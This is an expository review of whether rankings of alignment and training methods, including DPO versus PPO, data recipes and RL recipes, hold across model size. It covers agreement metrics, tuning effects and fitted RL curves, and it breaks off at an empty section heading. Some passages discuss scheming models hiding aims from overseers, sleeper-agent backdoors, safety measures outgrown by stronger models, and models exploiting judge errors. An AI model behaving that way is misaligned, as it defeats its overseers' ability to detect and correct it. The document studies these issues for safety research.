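# Testing whether rankings of alignment methods hold across model scale and capability gaps

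## What it means for a ranking of alignment methods to hold across scale

Alignment methods are techniques for getting an AI system to behave as its developers intend. Some train a language model on people's preferences between pairs of answers; others train it to withstand prompts written to extract harmful instructions. Researchers mostly choose among the many methods by experiment. They train copies of one model, each with a different method, score the copies on the same tests, and rank the methods by score. The models in these experiments are usually much smaller than the ones companies deploy. A scaling check repeats the comparison at another model size, in another model family, or with a wider gap in ability between the model being trained and its supervisor. Researchers run one to learn whether the method that scored highest on small models is still the best choice for large ones.

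### Why the comparisons happen on small models

Safety researchers use models weaker than the best available mainly to save compute. Greenblatt gives this reason in *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety*, and adds that weaker models make experiments more convenient. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to search for training methods against ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user at the expense of the truth). The models had roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, and the best method for each failure was chosen from roughly 150. A search that wide on a frontier model would take far more compute.

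In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They chose a pair with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters because each training run takes under two hours and because the two models differ a good deal in ability. A testbed is a small or artificial setup like this one that stands in for the system researchers actually care about.

Greenblatt expects research to rely more on small models as AI systems take over the labour and compute becomes the bottleneck. Suppose an experiment needs a million forward passes (single runs of a model on an input) and the AI researcher uses only 1,000 of its own to set it up. If an equally informative experiment could be run on a model that needs a hundredth of the compute, it would be worth doing even with ten times the labour, because total compute would fall about fiftyfold. Greenblatt grants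 that real trade-offs are messier, since small experiments rarely show everything a large one would.

### The inference from small to large

People who choose pretraining data, the text from which a language model first learns, commonly try every candidate dataset at one small scale and assume that the winner there will win at the target scale (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, *DataDecide*, 2025). *RegMix* (2024) calls this assumption the rank invariance hypothesis and supports it with high rank correlations among 64 data mixtures as models and training sets grew. To act on a small-scale ranking, an alignment researcher needs the same hypothesis to hold for alignment methods, but this evidence covers only data mixtures.

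If method A leads method B on a small model, the ranking flips on a larger one when B's improvement exceeds A's by more than A's original lead. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) states this condition and reports a measured case. A 35-million-parameter model reached a lower average loss (prediction error) when its training repeated a Wikipedia-derived dataset 36 times than when it repeated it 24 times, but at 80 million parameters, 24 repetitions did better. More careful work on the small model would have measured the original lead more precisely, but it would not have shown how the results of the two options change with model size.

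*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) presents the basic argument for scaling checks from a causal inference perspective. It argues that experiments on small proxy models cannot by themselves establish that a result carries over to larger ones, so researchers have to run additional experiments at a larger scale.

A concern specific to alignment is that a safety measure may work only because the system is too weak to get around it, as Garrabrant (2018) pointed out in *Robustness to Scale*. If method A leads because of such a measure, it would lose that lead once the model became capable enough to do so.

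The testbed is useful even to someone who can train the large model, because only the few methods that did well need to be rerun there, while the original search may have covered a hundred. König and colleagues allow that theory or a long record of similar results, as well as a rerun, can support an extrapolation, and Greenblatt favours methods with principled reasons to keep working on stronger models. For most alignment methods, though, a rerun is easier to get than a good theory of how the ranking changes with size.

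### Still working, still best, still ahead by as much

When somebody reports that the winning method "scales", the word can cover three claims. Effect persistence means that the method still beats the untreated baseline at the new scale, whether or not it still beats its rivals. Ranking stability means that the methods stay in the same order. A constant lead means that the winner's margin is as large as before. Here are some invented scores on a safety test, out of 100, where higher is better:

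| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 40 | 60 |
| Method A | 60 | 70 |
| Method B | 56 | 74 |
| Method C | 52 | 68 |
| Method D | 45 | 64 |

All four methods beat the untreated model at both sizes, so effect persistence holds. Ranking stability fails because Method A leads Method B by 4 points on the small model but trails it by 4 on the large one. When two methods swap order between scales like this, it is called a rank reversal.

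A researcher who reran only method A and the untreated model would see 70 against 60 and might reasonably report that the result had replicated. Chen and colleagues ran this kind of check, comparing their selected methods with the untreated versions on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Their results are good evidence that the methods keep working, but no evidence about whether they would still come first. A real experiment has shown the same pattern as the invented example. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained models with five methods that learn from a fixed dataset. All five beat the starting model at both 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, but the method that ranked last at 1.5 billion ranked first at 7 billion.

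Effect persistence can also fail. Wen and colleagues applied one of their top ideas to Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, and gained half a point, which is within the noise. In principle, a ranking could survive such a failure if every method fell to or below the baseline but the order stayed the same. Including the untreated model in the ranking helps catch this.

Whether a lead stays constant depends partly on the units. Method B's gain over no treatment shrinks from 16 points to 14, but it grows from 27% to 35% as a share of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score, the measure Chen and colleagues use. The methods rank the same in either unit at a given model size, because they share a baseline and a ceiling. Choosing a method doesn't require a constant lead. If A's margin over B fell from 4 points to 1, A would still be the right pick. A shrinking margin matters mainly when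 the model to be aligned is larger than the largest one tested.

Comparing rankings across scale assumes that the differences in score are not just chance. Training involves random choices, such as a model's initial weights and the order in which it sees the data, and a number called the seed fixes these choices. Repeating a run with several seeds shows how much its score varies by chance. Among the 1-billion-parameter models of Magnusson and colleagues, the standard deviation between seeds reached 2 percentage points for some datasets. With that much variation and only one run of each method at each size, a 4-point difference between A and B could plausibly be luck at either size, and so could the reversal.

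### Measuring agreement, and the cost of being wrong

Kendall's tau expresses the agreement between two rankings as a single number:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Four methods make six pairs. In the table, only A and B swap order, so five pairs agree and one disagrees, which gives a Kendall's tau of (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other.

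*TokEval* (2026) uses tau to check how well a ranking of 18 tokenizers, the programs that split text into the units a language model reads, holds across scale. Between the smallest models (about 222 million parameters) and the largest (1.27 billion), tau was 0.765, meaning that 18 of the 153 pairs of tokenizers swapped order. The ranking changed more between 596 million and 1.27 billion parameters, where tau was 0.752, than between 381 and 596 million, where it was 0.922, so stopping at 596 million would have made the order look nearly settled.

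Decision accuracy carries almost the same information in a form that is easier to read:

decision accuracy = pairs that the small-scale experiment orders correctly / all pairs

"Correctly" here means in the same order as in the large-scale experiment. Decision accuracy in the table is 5/6, or 0.83, while guessing would give about 0.5. Without ties, tau is twice the decision accuracy minus one. Magnusson and colleagues report that results from 150-million-parameter models correctly predict about 80% of comparisons at 1 billion parameters, which corresponds to a tau of about 0.6.

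Both measures weigh every pair equally. Someone who is going to use only one method cares about something narrower, the loss from having trusted the small-scale winner:

regret = best large-scale score − large-scale score of the small-scale winner

In the table, regret is 74 − 70, or 4 points. Regret can be zero even when the rankings agree poorly. If the large model had kept A first and reversed the order of B, C and D, tau and regret would both be 0. Regret can also be high when the rankings mostly agree. If a small experiment ranked 25 candidates, the number of datasets in *DataDecide*, and put the worst first but ordered the other 24 perfectly, it would get 276 of 300 pairs right, a decision accuracy of 0.92, but recommend the worst candidate.

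Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, calculates how much protection an agreement figure gives on its own. With five candidates, decision accuracy must be at least 0.995 to guarantee a loss of no more than 5 points out of 100. Such figures describe worst cases, and Viola states explicitly that they are not probabilities. In practice, agreement is a useful sign. Across 13 sets of small-model results from *DataDecide*, those that correlated better with the 1-billion-parameter results also tended to produce lower regret. Still, a scaling check that reports only a correlation omits regret, which is the number a practitioner would want and can be computed from the same scores.

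The last measure belongs to experiments in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced it along with the setup. They train a small model on correct answers and let it label fresh examples, errors included. A larger model, the student, then learns from those labels. Finally they train another copy of the larger model on correct answers, and its score serves as the ceiling. Performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

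PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60, the student 75 and the ceiling is 80, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 15/20, or 0.75. A student that scores the same as its supervisor has a PGR of 0.

On a single task with a fixed supervisor and ceiling, performance gap recovered (PGR) ranks methods in the same order as their raw scores. PGR is harder to compare between model pairs because the same value can represent different gains. A PGR of 0.5 means a gain of 2 points when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 4 points, but 15 points when the gap is 30. PGR is also noisier when the gap is small. With a 4-point gap, one point of chance variation in the student's score moves PGR by 0.25.

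### What "scale" refers to

Parameter count is the size of the model being trained, such as 1.5 billion or 7 billion parameters. The capability gap is the difference in ability between a weaker supervisor or judge and the stronger model it supervises, and it widens when the stronger model gets better or the supervisor gets worse. A model family is a set of models of several sizes from one developer, with similar data and architecture, such as Qwen 2.5 or Pythia. A ranking that holds when one of these changes may not hold when another does, so a result is hard to interpret unless the researchers say which they varied.

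### What a passed check leaves open

Passing the check supports only the claim that these methods kept their order on this test between the smallest and largest models tested. Applying the ranking to larger models still means assuming that it holds there. The observed trend gives that assumption some support, but the tokenizer results show how a trend can mislead. König and colleagues add that some behaviours emerge only above a certain size, so experiments on smaller models cannot study them at all. For example, a ranking that holds from 1 to 7 billion parameters is not evidence of how the methods compare on a failure that first appears at 100 billion.

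König and colleagues distinguish external validity, whether a result carries over to the target, from construct validity, whether the experiment measures the right thing. Rerunning an experiment at another model size addresses only external validity. If the testbed does not contain the failure that researchers are worried about, a ranking can stay the same at every size and still rank the methods on the wrong thing.

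This problem is most serious for scheming, in which a model hides its aims from its overseers, because researchers often study it in models that they have trained or prompted to misbehave. In *Lessons from building a model organism testbed*, Clymer and colleagues built a collection of such models to evaluate methods for detecting concealed misbehaviour. Although they mostly used a large model, a Llama with 70 billion parameters, they judged the results too artificial to transfer to powerful AI. They thought a more capable model would have helped with some of this, but most of their test scenarios would still have included a sentence explicitly announcing monitoring.

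Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* raises a related doubt about whether results from implanted misbehaviour apply to real scheming. Researchers create "sleeper agents" by training models to misbehave on a cue. Simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity can catch them, and ordinary further training can make the smaller ones forget the cue. Real scheming may be as easy to remove, or implanted misbehaviour may be shallow in a way that real scheming would not be. If it is shallow in that way, two removal methods could rank in the same order at every model size tested without that ranking being evidence of how they would compare on a real schemer.

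Burns and colleagues list similar gaps in their own setup. Their student models learned from human-written text, so human-level performance may be unusually easy to draw out of them. A weak model's mistakes may also differ from a human supervisor's, and a future model with good knowledge of people might copy human mistakes much more easily. A testbed built this way could underrate a method whose main merit is stopping the student from copying its supervisor's errors. Rerunning the comparison with a larger student does not remove either difference.

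## Predicting the large-scale winner from small runs in pretraining and reinforcement learning

Pretraining researchers have measured how often small experiments predict the large-scale winner much more thoroughly than alignment researchers have. Most of these measurements concern the choice of training data, because researchers can train a model on every candidate dataset at every size and check whether the ranking at small sizes holds at large ones. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, adds a complication, because a method can lead in a short run by improving sooner and still end up worse.

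### Ranking datasets with small models

For *DataDecide*, Magnusson and colleagues trained models on 25 data recipes, each a text corpus with its own filtering, deduplication and mixing. They trained 1,050 models, using three seeds at each of 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, but below 1 billion only one seed per recipe ran to completion. They scored the models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks and treated the ranking by three-seed average score at 1 billion parameters as correct.

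Each of the 150-million-parameter models used to reach 80% decision accuracy takes about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter model. Decision accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in experimental compute improves it by a similar amount.

Individual benchmarks differ widely from the average. ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, gives a usable ranking with five orders of magnitude less compute than the target models need. HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of a passage, takes far more. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the ranking is little better than guessing until the experiment uses partly trained copies of the 1-billion-parameter target models. A benchmark ranks recipes well when scores differ more between recipes than between runs of the same recipe with different random seeds. MMLU,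 a broad exam, does well because its scores vary little between seeds, and ARC Easy does well because its scores vary widely between recipes.

Changing the proxy metric can also make a benchmark useful when it is too hard for small models. Magnusson and colleagues recorded the probability that the small model gave to the correct answer instead of counting correct answers. On two coding benchmarks, this raised decision accuracy from near chance to about 80%, with the 1-billion-parameter models still ranked by correct answers. It did not help on two mathematics benchmarks.

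Magnusson and colleagues found that ranking recipes at one small size gave decisions at least as good, for the same compute, as any of eight scaling-law methods. These methods train models with each recipe at several small sizes, fit a scaling law (a formula for how performance changes with size or compute) to the results, and pick the recipe with the best predicted score at the target size. The better methods missed the true score at 1 billion parameters by about 3 percentage points on average, which is easily enough to put two similar recipes in the wrong order.

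Ranking at a single size works only if few recipes overtake each other between that size and the target. The 25 recipes form 300 pairs, so a decision accuracy of 80% means about 60 errors. If the scores contained no noise, these errors would be exactly the pairs that changed order between the two sizes. Noise causes some of the errors by misordering nearly tied recipes, so the true number of crossings is probably below 60. A perfect forecast of crossings could therefore improve on the simple ranking for at most about a fifth of pairs.

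Magnusson and colleagues nevertheless report that the trends they observed "cross over frequently" and that these crossings are hard to distinguish from noise. This is compatible with the earlier finding if many of the crossings happen below 150 million parameters, or between recipes that perform so similarly that their ranking keeps changing.

Rankings can be more stable when the candidates are blends of the same ingredients. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) used results from 512 data mixtures at 1 million parameters to predict the order of 256 other mixtures at 60 million. The best predictor reached a Spearman rank correlation of 0.986, where 1 means the predicted and actual rankings are identical. The estimates at 1 billion parameters are less certain because only 64 mixtures were available at that size.

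### How the learning rate can reverse a ranking

Magnusson and colleagues gave every data recipe the same training settings at a given model size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object that a company would tune the settings to whichever dataset it chose, so small runs should predict how datasets rank when each large model is tuned separately. They tested how well small runs predict this ranking for 23 data recipes, using more than 20,000 training runs and target models of up to 1 billion parameters.

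The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's weights, was the setting that mattered most. With standard learning rates, the small models' ranking had a Spearman correlation below 0.75 with the ranking of the tuned larger models. With very small learning rates, the correlation rose above 0.92 for small models from all three families tested (GPT-2, Pythia and OPT). Wang and colleagues recommend rates between 0.00001 and 0.000001, which are 10 to 100 times smaller than usual.

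They also found a reversal with no change in model size. They trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 on DCLM, a filtered web dataset, and on a version of DCLM with stricter removal of duplicates. DCLM did better at one ordinary learning rate, and the stricter version did better at a slightly higher one. If one team had run the first experiment on a small model and another team had run the second on a large one, they could easily have reported that the ranking depends on scale.

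Wang and colleagues explain the flip by looking at a single training step. If the learning rate is η, the step changes the loss on held-out text by approximately

change in loss = −ηa + ½η²c

Here a measures how well the direction of the step agrees with the direction that would reduce the held-out loss, and c measures how sharply the loss curves along the step, which determines how much a step that is too large raises the loss. Suppose dataset 1 has a = 1 and c = 10, and dataset 2 has a = 0.8 and c = 4. At η = 0.01 the first term dominates, and dataset 1 wins because it lowers the loss by 0.0095, while dataset 2 lowers it by 0.0078. At η = 0.1 dataset 2 wins because it lowers the loss by 0.06, while dataset 1 lowers it by 0.05.

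This explains the instability but doesn't show that comparing datasets at a tiny learning rate identifies the right one. In the same example, dataset 1's best learning rate is 0.1, which lowers the loss by 0.05, and dataset 2's is 0.2, which lowers it by 0.08. Dataset 2 is better after tuning, but a comparison at the tiny learning rate would have favored dataset 1. The recommendation rests on the experiments and on a proof for sufficiently wide random-feature models, a simplified kind of neural network.

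It is unclear whether training at a hundredth of the normal learning rate would work for alignment methods. These usually start from a pretrained model, and at such a low rate many of them might barely change its behaviour. The problem this was meant to fix applies more clearly to alignment methods, since a scaling check that uses one learning rate for every method can produce a ranking reversal that has nothing to do with scale.

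### Small models are harder to tune

Poor tuning does the most damage in small models, where people run their comparisons. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with randomly chosen settings and found that 7.9% came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. With 4 settings per size, they could see no scaling law. With 64, they could see one that extrapolated poorly, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. A comparison that tries three or four settings per method on a very small model may therefore mostly reflect which method happened to get good settings.

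Comparisons between model architectures show the same problem. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) compared standard models with looped ones, which reuse their layers, and grown ones, which get larger during training. With the same settings at every size, the looped and grown models appeared to scale better, but adjusting the standard model's learning rate with size improved its results substantially. The opposite error also occurred when one of the new designs lost its scaling advantage with settings tuned for the standard model, although it still did better at individual sizes.

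Some reversals are too large to dismiss as near ties. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, 24 repetitions led 36 by 0.139 nats (a unit of loss) after the ranking reversed, while 16 and 24 differed by only 0.008. The paper was comparing values of a training setting, and the best value changed as the model grew.

Careful tuning also does not settle which design will do better beyond the largest model tested. Lourie and colleagues compared two placements of a transformer's normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range. They tried at least 128 settings per design at each of three sizes, up to 134 million parameters, and "pre-norm" scaled better over that range. To extrapolate, they had to estimate the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. They predicted that "post-norm" would eventually win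 if this remaining loss could differ between the designs, but that pre-norm would stay ahead if it was the same for both. Both fits used the same measurements, so the predicted reversal came from the assumption about the remaining loss. Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm, partly because post-norm was harder to tune at every stage.

### Fast starters and high finishers in reinforcement learning

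In Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, "scale" mostly means the length of training. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, and tracked its pass rate on 1,000 problems held out from training. A small experiment in this setting is the early part of a long run. At a cost of more than 400,000 GPU-hours, they compared many design choices and combined the best into a recipe called ScaleRL. They describe each run with an S-shaped curve:

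R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after compute C, and R0 is the pass rate at the start. A is the pass rate that the run would approach with unlimited compute. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, so a lower Cmid means faster progress. B sets how steeply the curve climbs.

A method with a low Cmid and a low ceiling will lead at first but fall behind later. In a hypothetical example, two methods both start at R0 = 0.2 and have B = 1. Method X has a ceiling of 0.5 and Cmid = 1, and method Y has a ceiling of 0.7 and Cmid = 4.

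| Compute C | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.350 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.367 |
| 3.5 | 0.433 | 0.433 |
| 8 | 0.467 | 0.533 |
| 100 | 0.497 | 0.681 |

X leads until C = 3.5, so a researcher who stopped both runs at C = 2 would pick the wrong method. By then, however, X's lead has been shrinking since about C = 0.9 because Y improves faster. Fitting a curve to each run can take this trend into account, whereas comparing only the latest scores ignores it.

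Khatri and colleagues found this pattern for two design choices. Allowing the model to write longer answers slowed progress at first and raised the ceiling, and so did larger batches (more answers per training step). Their fitted values for the 8-billion-parameter model were:

| ScaleRL run | A | Cmid (GPU-hours) | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: batch of 768, answers up to about 14,000 tokens | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
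| Answers up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Batch of 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |

Both alternatives take more than four times as much compute to reach half their gain. When Khatri and colleagues extended the long-answer run, it overtook the standard run, as the fit had predicted.

They also compared ScaleRL with recipes based on four published ones: DeepSeek's GRPO, DAPO, Magistral and MiniMax-M1. ScaleRL had the highest ceiling, at 0.61, and they cite this comparison as evidence that a method can look better on a small budget and be worse on a large one. Training with the GRPO recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more answers reached the length limit. No smooth curve would predict this failure.

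How much a component helped depended on the rest of the recipe. In the basic recipe, doing the model's final calculation at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, but in the full ScaleRL recipe it made little difference at 8 billion parameters. CISPO, a formula for turning rewards into updates, had a much higher ceiling than DAPO's formula in the basic recipe and a similar one in the full recipe. DAPO's ceiling also depended on its clipping threshold, which limits how much a single update can change the model. Tuning can therefore change which method performs best in the long run, as well as which one improves fastest.

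### How far to trust a fitted ceiling

Khatri and colleagues trained ScaleRL three times and found that the estimated ceiling varied by up to 0.015 in either direction, so they treat differences within 0.02 as noise. Errors of that size in the ceilings of X and Y would put their crossing anywhere from C = 2.5 to C = 5, even if everything else were known exactly. The choice of curve affects the predicted ceiling more than this noise does. On the longest run, which levelled off near 0.65, the S-shaped curve fitted to early data predicted a ceiling of 0.645, while a power law fitted to the same data predicted 1.0.

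That forecast extended from 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, a factor of two, and most of their other checks also doubled the compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the S-shaped curve over nearly the same factor on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. It compared the curve with a formula that has no ceiling, in which the score rises by a constant amount each time compute doubles. The two were often nearly indistinguishable over the range used for fitting. Beyond that range, a model trained on mathematics alone followed the no-ceiling formula more closely, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. Forecasts held up well on mathematics benchmarks and less well on coding and planning.

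A short run may therefore reveal almost nothing about a method's final performance. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) notes that most of its reinforcement learning runs covered only the early part of the curve, before performance levelled off. The fits in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) were steadier, since leaving out the last 30% of a run lowered the estimated ceiling by only 1.6%. Even so, that paper treats fitted curves as an additional way to compare algorithms, not a substitute for long runs.

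These results also do not show that a ranking of reinforcement learning methods holds across model sizes. Khatri and colleagues trained a much larger model, Llama 4 Scout, with ScaleRL and with a version of ScaleRL lacking the precision fix. The full recipe did better, but they did not rerun the competing recipes on the larger model.

### What carries over to alignment methods

A small result from post-training gives some reason for optimism about predicting the large-scale winner from small runs. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared seven ways of selecting example answers to train on, first at 1.5 billion parameters and then at 7 billion. Of the 21 pairs, 17 kept their order, a decision accuracy of 0.81. The top two swapped places, but choosing the small model's winner would have lowered the score at 7 billion by only 0.02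 points. In a larger reversal, the third-placed recipe led the fourth by 2.8 points on the small model but trailed it by 2.5 on the large one.

The finding that tuning causes many apparent reversals is also somewhat reassuring, because researchers can improve their tuning. And the reinforcement learning evidence concerns algorithms that alignment researchers can use with a different reward.

The reward is also the weakest part of the analogy with alignment training. A program can check a mathematics answer just as reliably when the model becomes more capable. Alignment training often relies on a human or an AI judge, whose mistakes a more capable model may learn to exploit. Longer training could then raise the measured reward while making the model's behaviour worse. The S-shaped curve would not show this decline, because it describes only the measured reward.

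The pretraining evidence has a different limitation. The competing datasets all go through the same training procedure, while alignment methods differ in the procedure itself, and each has its own settings to tune. Lourie and colleagues do compare designs that differ in more than data, but they can rank them by pretraining loss because models with equal loss, trained on the same data, have similar capabilities. Alignment has no such common measure, since two models can predict text equally well and still differ in how often they deceive a user.

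The largest target models in *DataDecide* and in the experiments of Wang and colleagues have about 1 billion parameters, which is at the low end of the range for alignment testbeds and may be too small for some behaviours to appear. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) found in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* that larger models improved steadily on a set of hard mathematics problems as they trained on more data. A 1-billion-parameter model's score was noisy and drifted down, so a small-scale ranking by that score would be close to meaningless.

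Koh and colleagues addressed this by measuring the probability a small model assigns to a stronger model's worked solution, giving more weight to the parts where the stronger model was most confident. With models of under 100 million parameters, this measure reached a decision accuracy of 80.8% on the *DataDecide* recipes. An alignment researcher could similarly track the probability a small model assigns to a deceptive answer it never chooses. However, Koh and colleagues ran their ranking test on two easier benchmarks because the hard mathematics problems were too noisy at that scale, so it remains uncertain whether such a measure can rank methods on a behaviour that small models lack.

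## DPO against PPO across model sizes and datasets

Researchers were comparing alignment methods across model sizes before DPO existed. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) compared imitation of good answers with preference modelling, in which a model learns to predict which of two answers people prefer. Bai and colleagues (2022) then used human preferences to train models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), this training lowered the smaller models' scores on standard language benchmarks but raised the scores of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models on nearly all of them. Testing only the small models would have led to the conclusion that alignment reduces capability. However, these results compare models with and without this training, so they don't rank training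 methods.

Most later comparisons pit PPO, the older way of learning from preferences, against DPO, a simpler one.

### How the two methods learn

DPO and PPO usually start from a model trained to follow instructions by imitating good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Both then use pairs of answers to the same prompt, each pair labeled with the answer people preferred.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate reward model, which gives each answer a score r. If w is the preferred answer and l the rejected one, the reward model learns scores that fit the labels under this formula:

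P(people prefer w to l) = σ(r(w) − r(l))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Next, the language model writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far one update can move the model. The training maximizes the average of

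r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Here π(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y, and π_ref(y) is the probability of the same answer under a reference model, usually the SFT model. The second term penalizes drift from the reference, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without this penalty, training could more easily push the model toward strange answers that the reward model scores too highly.

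Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the reward model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set out the derivation. The model that maximizes the expression above gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for r gives β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the result into the preference formula gives a loss that needs only the two models' probabilities:

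DPO loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(w) / π_ref(w)) − log(π(l) / π_ref(l)) ] )

The first logarithm measures how much more likely the preferred answer has become since training began, and the second measures the same for the rejected answer. Their difference, times β, is the model's implied reward margin. The outer −log σ turns this margin into a loss that is large when the margin favours the rejected answer and shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss from its initial 0.69 to 0.63.

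The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. The loss can therefore fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. The lost probability then goes to answers that are not in the dataset.

### When PPO should win

Standard DPO is an offline method that learns from a fixed set of answers, while PPO is online and learns from answers the model writes during training. Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem by Song and colleagues that offline methods are sure to reach the best model only if the preference data covers the answers any candidate model might give. For the same guarantee, online reinforcement learning needs data that covers only the answers the best model would give. PPO should therefore have its largest advantage when the preference data is narrow.

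*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of how DPO can fail. A prompt has three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two with probability 0.5 each and never gives the third. The dataset contains one pair, in which people preferred the first answer to the second. A model that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time minimizes the DPO loss, because it never gives the second. PPO cannot learn this policy, because its penalty for an answer the reference model never gives is infinite.

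The example proves that the DPO loss permits such a model, but not that training would produce one. Real language models also give almost every answer some probability, so PPO's protection is only partial. PPO's reward model learns from the same narrow data, so it may score unfamiliar answers inaccurately. Experiments are needed to determine whether PPO's advantage holds in practice.

### Head-to-head results

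Xu and colleagues compared DPO and PPO on dialogue with Llama 2 7B and HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 170,000 human comparisons of assistant answers. With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO's answers won 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with ties for the rest. They also tested iterative DPO, which repeatedly generates new answers, labels them with a reward model and trains on them. PPO's lead over iterative DPO was smaller, at 36% to 28%, as expected from the coverage argument.

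Their only comparison across sizes used programming problems from the APPS benchmark and three Code Llama models. Test cases supplied the reward for PPO and the labels for iterative DPO, so neither method depended on a learned reward model. The scores below are the percentage of introductory problems that a model solved with five attempts:

| Code Llama | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
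| 7 billion | 30.0 | 20.9 | 29.4 |
| 13 billion | 33.7 | 33.0 | 36.4 |
| 34 billion | 38.6 | 34.2 | 44.4 |

PPO beat iterative DPO at every size, including on the two harder sets of problems. SFT came first at 7 billion parameters but lost to PPO at the larger sizes. Its lead at 7 billion was only 0.6 points, reported without error bars, so SFT and PPO may have been tied. PPO's lead at 34 billion was much larger, and choosing SFT based on the 7-billion-parameter results would have lost 5.8 points there on introductory problems and 7.9 on interview-level ones. As in Bai's experiments, reinforcement learning helped larger models more. One possible reason is that a weak model solves few problems and so seldom gets a reward.

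These results depended on careful tuning of PPO. With a batch size of 64 and none of the three improvements that Xu and colleagues identified, PPO solved only 18.0% of introductory problems at 34 billion parameters, while iterative DPO solved 34.2%. Normalizing the reward signal raised PPO's score to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and a slowly updated reference model raised it to 44.4%. Without these improvements, the ranking on these problems would have been reversed, although PPO still scored higher than DPO on dialogue.

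*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) reports a different ranking. It compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs, on summarization and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. PPO was not in the top group, which contained DPO, IPO (a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin), GRPO, best-of-N cloning (imitating the best of several sampled answers) and REINFORCE (a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO).

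This disagreement is weak evidence that model size matters, although Spangher and colleagues used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and Xu and colleagues used models of at least 7 billion. Spangher and colleagues used an online version of DPO that collects new preferences during training, which removes much of the disadvantage expected from the coverage argument. They tried three values each of the learning rate, the drift penalty and one algorithm-specific setting, but did not tune batch size, which mattered so much for PPO on code.

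The win rates were also too imprecise to separate algorithms that performed similarly. Each came from 200 prompts, scored by an AI judge that was right about 70% of the time. If the judge's mistakes were random, a true difference of 10 points between two algorithms would appear as 4 points, and each win rate had a standard error of about 3.5 points.

Spangher and colleagues also summarize earlier work on the Tulu models, which varied the preference data and found that PPO could slightly outperform DPO on several benchmarks. That work also examined larger reward models, but this changes the supervisor and does not show how the ranking depends on the size of the model being trained. Of these DPO and PPO comparisons, only the Code Llama experiment varied the trained model's size within one model family, and it used programming tests instead of human preferences.

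### Changing the data and keeping the model

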